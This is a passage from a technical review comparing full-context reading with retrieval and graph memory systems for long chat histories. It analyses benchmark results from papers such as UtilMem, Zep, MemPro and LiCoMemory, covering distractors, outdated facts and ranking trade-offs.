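| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82% | 22% |

The models scored high on short prompts, so they mostly had the necessary knowledge and could use it. Once the prompt reached 32,000 tokens, less than a third of a LongMemEval S history, they could no longer use that knowledge to find the needle. Accuracy fell further when the question named Saxony, the state that contains Dresden, because the models then had to take a second step and link the city to the state.

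Dialogue can have a similar mismatch in wording. In one ConvoMem example, a user breaks an ankle and later asks for a relaxing weekend plan. Full context still beat Mem0 by a wide margin on such questions, so the mismatch makes long prompts harder to read but doesn't make retrieval the better method.

### Evidence in many places

Many questions about a long conversation require several pieces of evidence. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, measured how much this matters. They collected 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens from 17 existing sources, marked the evidence for each question, and tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models. They used three measures besides length:

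- Scope is the evidence's share of the tokens in the prompt.
- Dispersion is the share of all the non-evidence text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.
- Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of reasoning that leads to the answer.

Suppose a transcript of 100,000 tokens contains three pieces of evidence, each 100 tokens long, that begin at tokens 10,000, 50,000 and 90,000. The evidence takes up 300 of the 100,000 tokens, so the scope is 0.3%. Of the 99,700 other tokens, 79,800 are between the first piece and the last, so the dispersion is 0.80. If the user had mentioned all three within one short session, the dispersion would be close to zero. LongMemEval places its evidence sessions at random, which gives an average dispersion of about a third for questions that need two sessions and about 0.7 for questions that need six.

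Qin and colleagues then estimated how much scores fall when length rises from the lower to the upper quartile within a task. The drop was 1.1 points for questions with low dispersion and 2.0 points for those with high dispersion. For questions with low and high scope, it was 0.75 and 1.64 points. The drop on dispersed evidence, which they call sharp, is small next to the losses that Chroma and NoLiMa report. This may be partly because the length quartiles within a task are fairly close together and partly because these models are newer.

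Scores differed more when scope and dispersion were considered together. Questions low on both scored 3.6 points above the average for their task and model, and questions high on both scored 2.9 points below it. These are correlations. Qin and colleagues did not move the evidence around within a fixed document, so questions with scattered evidence may also be harder in other ways.

### Length alone

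A model may do worse with a long prompt even when it has found all the evidence. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) summarizes an experiment by Du and colleagues (2025) in which adding irrelevant text lowered models' accuracy by 14% to 85%, although the models could retrieve and repeat everything they needed from the input. This would explain why note-taking helped GPT-4o so little on LongMemEval.

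Ma and Liu's own experiment, from December 2025, found no loss. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's codename. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text, some of which contradicted the facts. The model had to summarize the session or answer a question that depended on the facts. GPT-4o had all 12 right at turn 142, when Ma and Liu stopped for lack of time, and DeepSeek had all 12 right after 200 turns.

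At an average of 600 words per turn, GPT-4o's conversation would have reached about 114,000 tokens, almost exactly the length of a LongMemEval S history. GPT-4o did badly on those histories, so length can't account for the difference between the two results, but the tasks differ in other ways. Ma and Liu told the model at the start which facts to remember, and it restated them in its summaries, so recent copies were always near the end of the prompt. A LongMemEval user mentions a fact once, in passing, and the model can't tell that it matters until the question comes.

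The DeepSeek and GPT-4o results therefore support only the narrow conclusion that a model can hold on to a fixed set of instructions through a very long and noisy chat. This is useful for an assistant that has to follow a user's standing preferences, but it is little evidence that a model can recall incidental details. Ma and Liu also counted it as a success when GPT-4o questioned a user's request to rename the project, but in an ordinary conversation the new name might be the current one.

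### Models of autumn 2026

Recall among similar items has improved greatly. The main test is multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), in which a model reads a long conversation containing several similar requests and has to reproduce the response to one of them. For example, a user might ask for a poem about the sea eight times, and the model would have to return the sixth poem. The other seven poems are near-matches to the right one, and the attention calculation suggests that this kind of competition is hard to overcome.

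The scores below come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), the vendor blog CodingFleet and, for the two newest models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The longest prompts run from 512,000 to 1 million tokens.

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | Longest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% |
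| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

OpenAI's best score on the longest prompts rose from 36.6% in March 2026 to 96.3% in September. A LongMemEval S history is less than half as long as the shortest prompts in the table, so the best models should now have little trouble telling similar items apart in a conversation of that length. Newer models are not always better, though, as Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6. MRCR also doesn't show whether models have overcome the NoLiMa problem, because its questions directly describe the request the model has to find.

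Models have improved less at following connections across a long prompt. GraphWalks gives a model a long list of links between nodes and asks which nodes can be reached from a starting point in a given number of steps. According to Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 (F1) with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with 1 million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. The longer prompts contain larger graphs, as Hong and colleagues point out, so the drop reflects both the added length and a harder problem.

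Independent tests of reasoning over documents give mixed results. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* uses 10,000 to 100,000 tokens of documents and asks questions that require information from several places in them. In November 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had the top score, 88.7%, and Step 5 Preview scored 88.3%.

Scores are much lower on medical records. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* uses a test from Wisedocs, a company that makes software for reviewing medical claims. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* describes ten invented cases of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, each with 50 to 150 summaries of medical documents. An answer passes if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, at 43.9%. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy score, at 98.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest completeness score, at 64.8%. The strongest models now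 make few false statements, and most of their failures are omissions.

Length may not be the main cause of those omissions. The records are shorter than a LongMemEval history, and the grading requires every step of the reference answer's reasoning, so a model might fail on a short record too. The test has no focused version to check this. Claude Opus 5 scored 86.1% for completeness in August, well above November's best, so the grading also seems to have changed.

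Even so, omissions of this kind matter for the choice between full context and retrieval. One question is whether the record documents a formal refusal of surgery. It does not, but confirming that requires reading every visit, and a handful of search results doesn't include them all.

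## UtilMem: adding misleading sessions to complete evidence

The distractors in Chroma's tests were single sentences among essays, but misleading text in a chat history can fill whole sessions. In *UTILMEM*, Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026) measured how much such sessions harm an answer when the prompt also contains all the evidence.

UtilMem has 1,717 questions about synthetic chat histories that average about 120,000 tokens. The subjects are university coursework, personal finance, mental health, fitness training and company filings. Each question calls for a long answer, such as a single financial plan that covers debts in collection, a disputed hospital charge, savings for a move, a car, and whether to rent or buy. The evidence is typically spread over three to six sessions.

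A language model wrote each distractor by picking 5 to 10 keywords from an evidence session and using them in a chat on another subject. One question asks how the user's body responded as their long runs got longer, and its distractor is about a robotic vehicle on a two-and-a-half-hour field test. Another is about a user who freezes in therapy, and its distractor is about a rescue dog that freezes at the vet. The model had instructions not to contradict the evidence, so UtilMem doesn't test how systems handle outdated versions of a fact.

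### The interference test

Qing and colleagues gave the reader the gold sessions plus *k* extra ones, in shuffled order. The extra sessions were either similar ones, written as above, or unrelated ones from the benchmark's other subjects. Two judge models compared each answer with one that the same reader had written from the gold sessions alone, and marked it from 1 to 10. The score rescales the average mark so that the clean answer gets 100:

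score = (average mark − 1) / 9 × 100

A second measure is the number of added sessions that brings the score down to 75, which removes a quarter of the clean score.

| Reader | Similar sessions that remove a quarter | Score, 10 similar | Score, 10 unrelated | Score, 40 similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.5 | 48.2 | 66.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.7 | 59.2 | 69.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.2 | 63.1 | 71.3 | 57.2 |

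Every increase in *k* lowered the score, and the first few sessions caused most of the drop. Qwen3-Max lost about 37 points to the first ten similar sessions and only 6 more to the next thirty. At *k* = 10, similar sessions lowered the score by 8 points more than unrelated ones for Qwen3-Max and by almost 19 more for Qwen3-30B. At *k* = 40, unrelated sessions had cut the scores to between 57 and 60, and for the two larger models the kind of session changed the score by at most about four points.

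The figures of 1.5 to 2.2 sessions probably overstate the harm. The score of 100 at *k* = 0 comes from a light paraphrase of the clean answer. A long financial plan can be organized in many ways, so any change to the prompt may produce a different plan, which can score lower against the reference without being less useful. Some of the steep early drop may therefore come from changing the prompt, regardless of what was added. This affects similar and unrelated sessions alike, so the gap between them is better evidence of harm.

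With Qwen3-235B as the reader, plain retrieval scored 59 on the whole benchmark, about the same as when the model was given complete evidence and ten similar sessions. Retrieval scores were almost the same with three embedding models of very different sizes. Even when the search found at least 80% of the evidence, 53% of the mental-health answers scored 6 or lower, which means a clear loss for the user.

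Mem0 scored 17.3. In one case, a user wanted a plan for managing cash with their wife, and Mem0 returned notes from a chat about a Monopoly-style game, such as one about keeping 30–40% of "game cash" in reserve. The reader replied that it couldn't make a real financial plan from these.

### Why a search finds the worst distractors

A search ranks items by how much they resemble the question, so the top *k* contain some of the evidence plus other items that resemble the question. In a personal history, these other items are often old versions of the same fact, similar events, and general advice the assistant once gave on the subject.

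Suppose the user has a regular meeting, a standup, with a colleague named Alex. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, use a standup that moves from 9:30 to 10:45. With some invented details, the history might contain these messages:

- In March, the user says, "My standup with Alex is at 9:30."
- In April, the user complains that the standup with Alex ran over again.
- In April, the assistant recommends holding standups at the same time every day.
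- In May, the user says, "Alex pushed our morning catch-up to 10:45."
- Hundreds of other messages are about recipes, holidays and a leaking tap.

The user then asks, "What time is my standup with Alex?" The March message is closest in wording and probably ranks first. The May message has the right answer, but it calls the meeting a catch-up, so the two April messages may outrank it. With *k* = 1, the reader gets only the old time, with no sign that it changed. With *k* = 4, it gets both times and must infer from the dates that the second replaced the first. Four random messages would probably be about recipes and the tap, which wouldn't mislead the reader about the meeting time.

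Embeddings don't solve this, because sentences about the old time and the new one are about the same thing. In Deng and Sinchaisri's synthetic test, embedding search almost always found the current value but also returned obsolete ones. When the store kept every version as a separate fact, 70.3% of the prompts contained an outdated value, usually beside the current one. That rate is high partly because they made 80% of the facts change at least once. The two small open models that read the prompts usually didn't repeat the old value. Of the 154 prompts with an outdated value in one run, Qwen2 7B repeated it in 45 and Llama 3.2 3B in 67.

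The outdated text does much more harm through its content than through its length. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested 462 questions asked after a fact had been corrected. Accuracy was 90.7% when memory still contained a conclusion drawn from the old fact, 99.6% when it did not, and 99.1% when an unrelated statement of the same length replaced that conclusion.

Outdated facts are harder still to handle when the new message doesn't mention them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. It tested the memory system LightMem with GPT-4o mini as the reader. For questions such as whether the user still cycles to work, the search returned both the old and the new evidence in 71% of cases and ranked the old evidence first in 88%. The old session ranks high because the question names the old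 habit. When the question only asked for a commuting plan, the old evidence came first in 25.5% of cases. Having the new evidence was often not enough, and the reader still failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the questions that took the old habit for granted.

### Selected text against the whole text

Reading everything might be safer than searching if a search collects the worst distractors. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) ran both comparisons, though on documents instead of conversations. Its system splits a long prompt into chunks of about 140 tokens, ranks them using the reader model's own internal states, and gives the highest-ranked chunks to the same model as ordinary text.

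The first comparison used NoLiMa, the test whose needles share no important words with the question. The prompt always contained the gold chunk, plus either retrieved distractors or the same number of random ones. Retrieved distractors lowered accuracy more, and the gap grew with the number of distractors. The second comparison used LOFT, a benchmark built to test whether long prompts can replace retrieval. The reader did better with only selected chunks than with the full text, at every number of chunks tested.

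These results fit together because the full text also contains the retrieved distractors. A 128,000-token document has about 900 chunks of this size. Suppose one is gold and nine are near-matches. A search for ten chunks might return these ten, while the random condition pairs the gold chunk with nine harmless ones. The full text contains the gold chunk, the nine near-matches and about 890 others. Retrieved text is therefore harder to read than random text of the same length, but easier than the whole document. Nobody can use the random condition in practice, because it requires knowing which chunk is gold.

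The attention calculation in the previous section ranks the three prompts in the same order. A real search may miss the gold chunk, so selection is better only when the extra 890 chunks would harm the reader's answers more than missing evidence does.

That condition was easy to meet in some of these tests. On NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens, Nemotron-3-Nano, a small NVIDIA model, scored 1.0% from the full text and 24.8% with selection, so it could hardly read the full text. On HELMET, another long-document benchmark, selection also scored higher, but full context came close enough that Kinderman and colleagues call it a strong baseline. They restricted these experiments to questions whose evidence sits in a few chunks, and counting events over 50 chat sessions would be a much less favorable test for selection.

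### The trade-off in *k*

Increasing *k* raises the chance that the prompt contains the evidence and lowers the chance that the reader uses it correctly. In the terms of the earlier formula, for raw-history retrieval:

accuracy(k) ≈ r(k) × u(k)

Here r(k) rises with *k* and u(k) usually falls. UtilMem's test included all the evidence at every *k*, which fixes r at 1, so its scores could show only the effect of u. In a real search both r and u change with *k*, and accuracy typically rises and then falls. Kinderman and colleagues found this pattern on NoLiMa.

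Going from one *k* to a larger one pays only if r grows by a larger factor than u shrinks. The recall figures in Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Look and What to Use*, allow a rough calculation. Their system, MemLoc, retrieves whole sessions, and its first search found these shares of the gold sessions:

| Benchmark | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Loss in reader accuracy that cancels the gain from 5 to 10 |
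|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | 83.9% | 90.4% | 94.5% | 4.4% |
| LongMemEval-M | 55.9% | 65.6% | 72.2% | 9.1% |
| LoCoMo | 66.8% | 77.1% | 90.1% | 14.4% |

On LoCoMo, for example, 77.1 / 90.1 = 0.856, so ten sessions beat five as long as the reader keeps at least 85.6% of its accuracy. On LongMemEval-S, the search is already good at five sessions, so a small loss in reading accuracy cancels the gain from adding more. The calculation treats recall as the chance of having enough evidence, which is too generous for questions that need several sessions. For those questions, r starts lower and a larger *k* helps more.

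A small *k* can fail badly when facts change. *SAGE* (2026) describes a user whose health status went from "Excellent" to "Poor". The top ten results missed that update but included an older one, from "Good" to "Excellent". In that test, 36 of the 39 errors on questions about updated facts occurred because relevant memories were in the store but ranked below tenth. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) reports that a selection step after the search also discards retrieved turns needed for the answer.

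Not all extra items are harmful. In *Memory Makes the Difference*, Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) had a model sort retrieved turns by role, then tested GPT-4o with different mixtures. On LongMemEval-M, adding misleading turns to those containing the answer changed the accuracy mark on some questions, and 42% of these changes were improvements. On a second dataset, improvements and declines were equally common. The misleading turns did much less damage than in UtilMem, perhaps because ordinary retrieved turns are less confusing than sessions written to confuse. Turns that clarify the question, such as one that identifies the user's manager, mostly helped, though there were few of them. In the same tests, answer accuracy generally rose and then fell as *k* increased from 0 to 100 turns.

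### Removing distractors after the search

A system can escape part of the trade-off by searching widely and then passing on less. MemLoc retrieves ten sessions. A smaller model, trained for this purpose, reads each one and lists the numbers of the passages that bear on the question. It then compares the listed passages across sessions and reranks the sessions. The reader receives the best three in full, with the passage numbers as pointers. Wang, Lin and colleagues added these steps one at a time, with GPT-4o mini as the reader:

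| What the system does | LongMemEval-S | LongMemEval-M | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search only | 65.6% | 44.2% | 45.9% |
| + extracting passages | 66.0% | 45.6% | 47.1% |
| + reranking sessions | 66.6% | 48.4% | 57.0% |
| + pointers to passages | 67.2% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| Extracted passages only | 56.6% | 36.4% | 41.3% |

Accuracy rises by 11.5 points on LoCoMo, 7.6 on LongMemEval-M and 1.6 on LongMemEval-S. The last gain amounts to only eight questions and may be noise, since the complete system scored 68.4% on the same benchmark in another of the paper's tests. Much of the benefit probably comes from better ranking. Reranking raised the share of gold sessions in the top three by 11 points on LoCoMo, 7.5 on LongMemEval-M and 4 on LongMemEval-S, so the benchmarks where ranking improved most also gained the most accuracy.

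Passing on only the extracted passages did 4.5 to 9 points worse than no filtering. Extraction removes the conversation around the passages, along with any passages the locator missed. Pointing to a passage within its session avoids both problems but makes the prompt longer. The locator also has to read every retrieved session for every question, which took about half a second per session.

Reranking by relevance doesn't show which of two appointments is current, since both are relevant. Deng and Sinchaisri compared two remedies. Telling the reader model to use the most recent dated line raised accuracy with BM25 from 62.9% to 65.4%. Removing replaced values from the search index raised it to 84.2%.

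Chao and colleagues had a similar result with a prototype called CUPMem. Whenever a new session arrives, a model checks which stored memories the session invalidates and marks them as outdated. With GPT-4o mini as the reader, CUPMem scored 68.0% on their benchmark, compared with 8.7% when the same model read the history directly, shortened to fit its context window. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models that read the whole history, scored 55.2%. CUPMem's largest gains were on questions that mention the old state. On requests that mention neither the old nor the new state, such as the one for a commuting plan, it scored 32% and 43% on the benchmark's two kinds of conflict, below Gemini's 71% and 55%.

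Marking old facts depends on recognizing that two messages are about the same thing. A missed match leaves both values in the store, and a false match silently removes a value that is still current. Deng and Sinchaisri's synthetic messages came from a few templates with a fixed list of things that could change, so a simple rule could link most of them. They also tried several linking methods on 32 update questions from the LongMemEval benchmark, and the best one linked the old and new statements in 2.

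## Zep and other systems: when extra retrieval steps hurt questions about one session

Marking outdated facts, reranking and following links are meant mainly for questions whose evidence is scattered or has changed. When one session holds the whole answer, a plain search often finds it, so an extra step adds little and may hurt. LongMemEval has 156 questions of this kind: 70 about what the user said, 56 about what the assistant said and 30 that ask for advice suited to the user's preferences. On preference questions, the judge accepts any response that uses the user's personal information correctly, even if it misses some points in the grading notes.

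With so few questions of each type, only large gaps between methods can be statistically significant. If two methods disagree on *n* questions and one method gets all of them right, McNemar's test gives p = 2 / 2ⁿ, which is 0.06 for five questions and 0.03 for six. A gap of fewer than six questions therefore can't be significant at the 5% level. A six-question gap is 8.6 percentage points on questions about the user's words, 10.7 on the assistant's words and 20 on preferences.

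### How Zep builds and searches its graph

Zep is a commercial memory service. In *Zep*, its developers Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe a graph memory with three layers: the original messages, the entities and facts extracted from them, and summaries of closely connected groups of entities.

When a message arrives, a model reads it and the four messages before it, then lists the people, places and things involved. The system searches the graph for similar entities, and the model decides whether each listed entity is new. The model then extracts facts that each link two different entities, and works out their dates from expressions such as "two weeks ago".

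Zep can store four times with each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system added it, and when the system retired it. If a user changes gyms on 3 May, the model should detect that the new membership contradicts the old one. Zep then gives the old fact an end date of 3 May but keeps it, so it can still answer a question about the previous gym. Mem0's DELETE operation would have removed the old fact.

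A question goes through three steps:

1. **Search.** Zep looks for facts, entities and group summaries by embedding similarity and by BM25. It can also follow links outwards from a starting node.
2. **Rerank.** Zep can merge the rankings, favor facts that come up often in the conversation, favor facts close to a chosen node, or have a model score each candidate against the question.
3. **Assemble.** A program writes out the chosen facts with their date ranges, followed by the entities and their summaries.

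In the LongMemEval test, the reader received the 20 most relevant facts and entity summaries, about 1,600 tokens instead of 115,000. It received no original messages, although the graph stores them and links each fact to its source.

### Zep's results by question type

Rasmussen and colleagues tested two readers between December 2024 and January 2025. GPT-4o mini built the graph for both.

| Questions | GPT-4o mini, full context | GPT-4o mini, Zep | GPT-4o, full context | GPT-4o, Zep |
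|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user said | 81.4% | 92.9% | 81.4% | 92.9% |
| What the assistant said | 81.8% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 80.4% |
| Preference | 30.0% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 56.7% |
| All 500 | 55.4% | 63.8% | 60.2% | 71.2% |

Among single-session questions, Zep did worse than full context only on those about what the assistant had said. Over all 156 single-session questions, GPT-4o answered 127 correctly with Zep and 116 with the whole transcript, so the extra retrieval steps helped on balance.

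With GPT-4o, the number of correct answers fell from 53 with full context to 45 with Zep, a drop of 14.2 points. The paper overstates this loss as 17.7% because it divides the drop by Zep's own lower score. It calculates its gains by dividing by the full-context score, which would make the loss 15.0%.

The eight-question gap between full context and Zep is probably not due to chance. Full context missed only three of the 56 questions, so Zep can have answered at most three that full context got wrong. The disagreements must therefore have split somewhere between 8 to 0 and 11 to 3 in favor of full context, which gives p between 0.008 and 0.057. With GPT-4o mini, Zep loses by only three or four questions, too few to be significant however the disagreements split.

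Rasmussen and colleagues don't explain the loss and say only that it needs more research and engineering. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o added 12.8 points when the model read the transcript, but only 5.4 points when it read Zep's facts. A better model can't recover what its prompt doesn't contain, so some answers were probably missing from the facts it was given. Either the extraction step dropped them or the search didn't return them, and the test can't distinguish the two. Facts that link two entities can represent a statement like "the user owns a Sony camera" much better than a long reply that lists ten suggestions in a particular order.

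On an easier benchmark called Deep Memory Retrieval, the extra steps made almost no difference. Each of its 500 conversations has about 60 messages. GPT-4o mini scored 98.2% with Zep and 98.0% with the whole conversation in its prompt, a difference of one question. Rasmussen and colleagues consider the benchmark too small and too simple to evaluate memory systems.

### LiCoMemory

*LiCoMemory* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph only as an index. Its top layer holds a summary and keywords for each session, the middle layer short statements that link two entities, and the bottom layer the original chunks of dialogue. A search moves down from summaries to statements to chunks, and the reader receives items from all three layers. With GPT-4o mini as the reader, LiCoMemory scored 73.8% on LongMemEval, against 62.6% for Mem0 and 58.6% for Zep.

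The paper reports its largest gains on multi-session and temporal questions. It doesn't describe any loss on single-session questions or offer a reason for one, but single-session accuracy can be roughly estimated from its other scores. The overall score of 73.8% is 369 correct answers, including 86 on multi-session questions (64.7%), 95 on temporal questions (71.4%) and 63 on knowledge updates (80.8%). That leaves 125 correct answers on the 156 single-session questions, or 80%.

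In its developers' test with GPT-4o mini, Zep got 123 of the same questions right, while full context got about 111. LiCoMemory's total of 125 therefore shows no sign of a general loss on single-session questions. That total could still include a loss on one type, as Zep's does, but LiCoMemory is less likely to lose the assistant's words because it gives the reader original dialogue.

### Rewriting can lose the assistant's words

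The clearest loss comes from memory construction. *MemPro* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to improve a working memory system. Over 15 rounds, the agent studies the system's failures on 50 LongMemEval questions, edits its prompts and code, and tests the new version. The final system scored 79.0% overall with GPT-4o mini, but only 60.7% on questions about what the assistant said. Plain retrieval scored 98.2% on those questions, a difference of 21 out of 56.

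MemPro stores a summary of each session. Liu and colleagues explain that these questions often depend on the assistant's exact wording, which a summary loses. Their published prompt for writing the summaries probably makes this worse. It asks for one paragraph of plans, decisions, preferences, problems and specific facts, and bans phrases like "The user said", so a reader may not be able to tell whether a suggestion came from the user or the assistant. The coding agent also had little chance to notice the problem, since only about six of its 50 practice questions were of this type.

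With Qwen3-30B in place of GPT-4o mini, the same system scored 98.2% on these questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that a weaker model writes summaries that lose more. Their results for other systems only partly support this:

| Method | User's words, GPT-4o mini | Preference, GPT-4o mini | Assistant's words, GPT-4o mini | Assistant's words, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 87.1% | 36.7% | 89.3% | 87.5% |
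| Plain retrieval | 90.0% | 53.3% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| A-Mem | 92.9% | 46.7% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| GAM | 75.7% | 70.0% | 94.6% | 66.1% |
| MemoryOS | 80.0% | 30.0% | 64.3% | 92.9% |
| MemPro | 98.6% | 86.7% | 60.7% | 98.2% |
| Mem0 | 81.4% | 60.0% | 41.1% | 26.1% |
| LightMem | 87.1% | 68.2% | 32.1% | 31.3% |

MemoryOS also did much better with Qwen, but GAM, another system that writes summaries, did much worse, so neither model is simply the better summarizer. In MemPro's runs, the same model wrote the summaries and answered the questions, so switching to Qwen could have helped at either stage. Mem0 and LightMem did badly with both models. A-Mem, which keeps the text of each turn alongside its notes, did well with both.

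Liu and colleagues ran MemPro and GAM themselves and took most of the table's other scores from earlier papers. Three of the Mem0 and LightMem scores don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 56 or 30 questions, so those runs may have left some questions out. MemPro's scores match whole numbers out of all 500 questions, although the paper describes a test on the 450 that the coding agent hadn't seen. They may include the practice questions, which would inflate them. These problems couldn't produce a gap of 21 questions, but they make small differences between rows meaningless.

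Rewriting chats as short notes helps with questions about preferences. Four of the five systems at the bottom of the table beat plain retrieval on these questions, probably because a note that the user owns a Sony camera is easier to match than the original chat. MemPro answered 16 more questions correctly than plain retrieval about what the user said and preferred, but 21 fewer about what the assistant said.

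### Extra sessions add noise

In *Back to Basics*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra sessions hurt performance on LoCoMo, where they found that most questions need evidence from a single session. Their system, Nano-Memory, retrieves three sessions, and GPT-4o mini uses them to answer the question.

| What the reader received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the retrieved sessions without the evidence | 5.26 |
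| All three sessions | 19.62 |
| Only the correct session | 21.09 |
| Relevant passages from all three sessions | 22.66 |

The 19.62 comes from a separate test in the same paper, but the conditions appear to be the same. Removing the wrong sessions, which is possible only in an oracle test, gained about 1.5 points, or 7% of the score. Wu and colleagues also cite the score of 5.26 as evidence that irrelevant sessions mislead the reader. This support is weak, because a reader without the evidence needed to answer would score badly even if nothing misled it.

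The best result came from adding a step in which a second model reads the three sessions and copies out only the passages relevant to the question. This cut the prompt from 2,685 tokens to 1,403 and raised the score from an LLM judge from 43.4% to 48.8%. MemLoc, which passes on whole sessions with pointers, did worse when it gave the reader model only extracted passages, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the filter selects them.

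F1 alone isn't enough to show whether filtering helps, because it favors short answers. On LongMTBench+, another of the paper's benchmarks, Nano-Memory beat the full history on F1 (42.4 against 36.1) but scored lower with the judge (64.2% against 67.4%). On LoCoMo, filtering improved both measures. The paper doesn't test filtering separately on LongMemEval's single-session question types.

### Ranking changes can demote a correct result

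*Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) tested Engram, an open-source memory system. Engram's search ranked the correct session first for 64 of the 70 questions about what the user had said, 46 of the 56 about what the assistant had said, and 11 of the 30 about preferences.

One addition Deng tried was RM3, a form of query expansion that runs a BM25 search, adds common words from the best results to the question, and searches again. This helps when the question is short and the first results are on the right subject. If the first results are about something else, the added words pull the second search further off topic. For example, if the question about a commute first returned a chat about train travel in Japan, the second search might look for Tokyo and rail passes.

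On questions about the user's words, RM3 put the correct session first 7.1 percentage points less often, a loss of five questions out of 70. Deng's 95% interval for the loss runs from one question to ten, but by McNemar's test a net loss of five can't be significant. RM3 changed nothing on any of the 30 preference questions, where the basic search did worst. First place also matters less when the reader receives ten sessions, because a session that drops from first to third is still in the prompt. In Engram's standard configuration, the correct session was among the first ten results 93.2% of the time.

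Deng's results on LoCoMo have a much larger sample and show a ranking signal doing the damage. Engram combines word matching and embeddings with a weight *w*:

score = (1 − w) × BM25 score + w × cosine similarity

Suppose the correct turn contains a rare name from the question and has a scaled BM25 score of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.40. Another turn on the same subject has a BM25 score of 0.70 and a cosine of 0.75. BM25 alone ranks the correct turn first. Weighting the two scores equally (w = 0.5) gives the correct turn 0.70 and the other turn 0.725, so the correct turn drops to second.

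With MiniLM, the small embedding model that also did badly in Wang's tests, a weight of 0.5 lowered first-place hits in LoCoMo's category 4 by 7.2 points, with an interval of 3.7 to 10.7. Deng labels this category open-domain, but in LoCoMo's own numbering it contains the 841 single-hop questions, and the interval is too narrow for the 96 open-domain ones. The loss therefore seems to be about 60 questions of the kind that can be answered from one session.

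With a larger embedding model, BGE-large, the overall effect became a gain of about three points, mostly in the category that LoCoMo's numbering assigns to multi-hop questions. The best weight also differs from question to question. With MiniLM, choosing the best weight for every question would have raised first-place hits from 53.9% to 65.7%, but Deng found no rule that could predict it.

LiCoMemory's ranking has the same weakness in principle. It scores each statement by

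score = [2 × S × T / (S + T)] × exp[−(age / median age)^0.1]

where S measures how well the session's summary matches the question and T how well the statement itself does. The first part is low if either S or T is low. If the commute comes up in a chat about audiobooks, T might be 0.9 and S only 0.3, for a combined 0.45. A less relevant statement from a session about commuting, with 0.6 on both, gets 0.6 and ranks higher.

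The second part favors recent statements. A statement ten times older than the median keeps 28% of its score, while one a tenth as old keeps 45%. An old statement with a match of 0.8 would therefore score 0.23, and a recent one with a match of 0.55 would rank above it at 0.25.

Huang and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied the exponent, which is 0.1 above. A stronger preference for recent statements improved accuracy on knowledge updates until it levelled off, but caused mild losses on other questions. Up to 0.1 the gains outweighed the losses, and beyond that overall accuracy dropped sharply. Without any preference for recent statements, accuracy on updates fell from 80.8% to 51.9%, so it is reasonable for a system that has to handle both updated and unchanged facts to accept a small loss on old, unchanged ones.

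Other steps have no measurable effect. Engram processes new conversations in 13 stages, including emotion tagging and gradual forgetting. On 301 LoCoMo questions, removing the extraction stage eliminated the pipeline's entire gain, while removing any one of eleven others changed no results. The remaining stage, which reranks memories by apparent importance, pushed five correct results out of first place and moved one into it. This net loss of four is too small to prove that the stage does harm, but the result gives no reason to keep it.

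### Where the loss is real

Retrieval itself doesn't hurt accuracy on single-session questions. Plain retrieval beat full context on all three types in Wang's test, and did so again in the scores Liu and colleagues collected. There, it got 134 of the 156 questions right with GPT-4o mini and 140 with Qwen3-30B, while full context got 122 right with each model.

The loss is well supported only for questions about the assistant's words, in systems that give the reader rewritten notes without the original messages. It appeared with both readers for Mem0 and LightMem, but only with GPT-4o mini for MemPro. For Zep, it is large enough to trust only with GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues suggest storing excerpts of the assistant's original replies next to the summaries, which would take some storage and make the prompt slightly longer.

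## Graph memory compared with flat memory

A flat memory stores each item separately, while a graph memory links them. The links should help with questions whose evidence is spread across several sessions. Published scores don't show whether they do, because graph systems usually also differ from flat ones in how they extract facts and how much text they give the model that answers. Hu and colleagues therefore built flat and graph memories from the same components and compared the options at each stage.

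### The parts of a memory system

They break a memory system into six parts:

- **Keys** are the texts that the search compares with the question, such as summaries, facts, keywords or names.
- **Values** are the texts that the reader receives.
- The **query** is the question, which some systems rewrite before searching.
- The **index** is the arrangement of the keys, along with the rules for adding, updating and merging them. A graph index also has links.
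- **Retrieval** is the procedure for finding keys and getting from them to values.
- **Answering** is how the reader uses the values, e.g. whether it takes notes first.

Keys and values can be the same text or different texts. In the commute example, the key might be the extracted sentence, and the value might be either that sentence or the whole session about audiobooks. Zep uses facts as both keys and values.

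### Following links from the first nodes found

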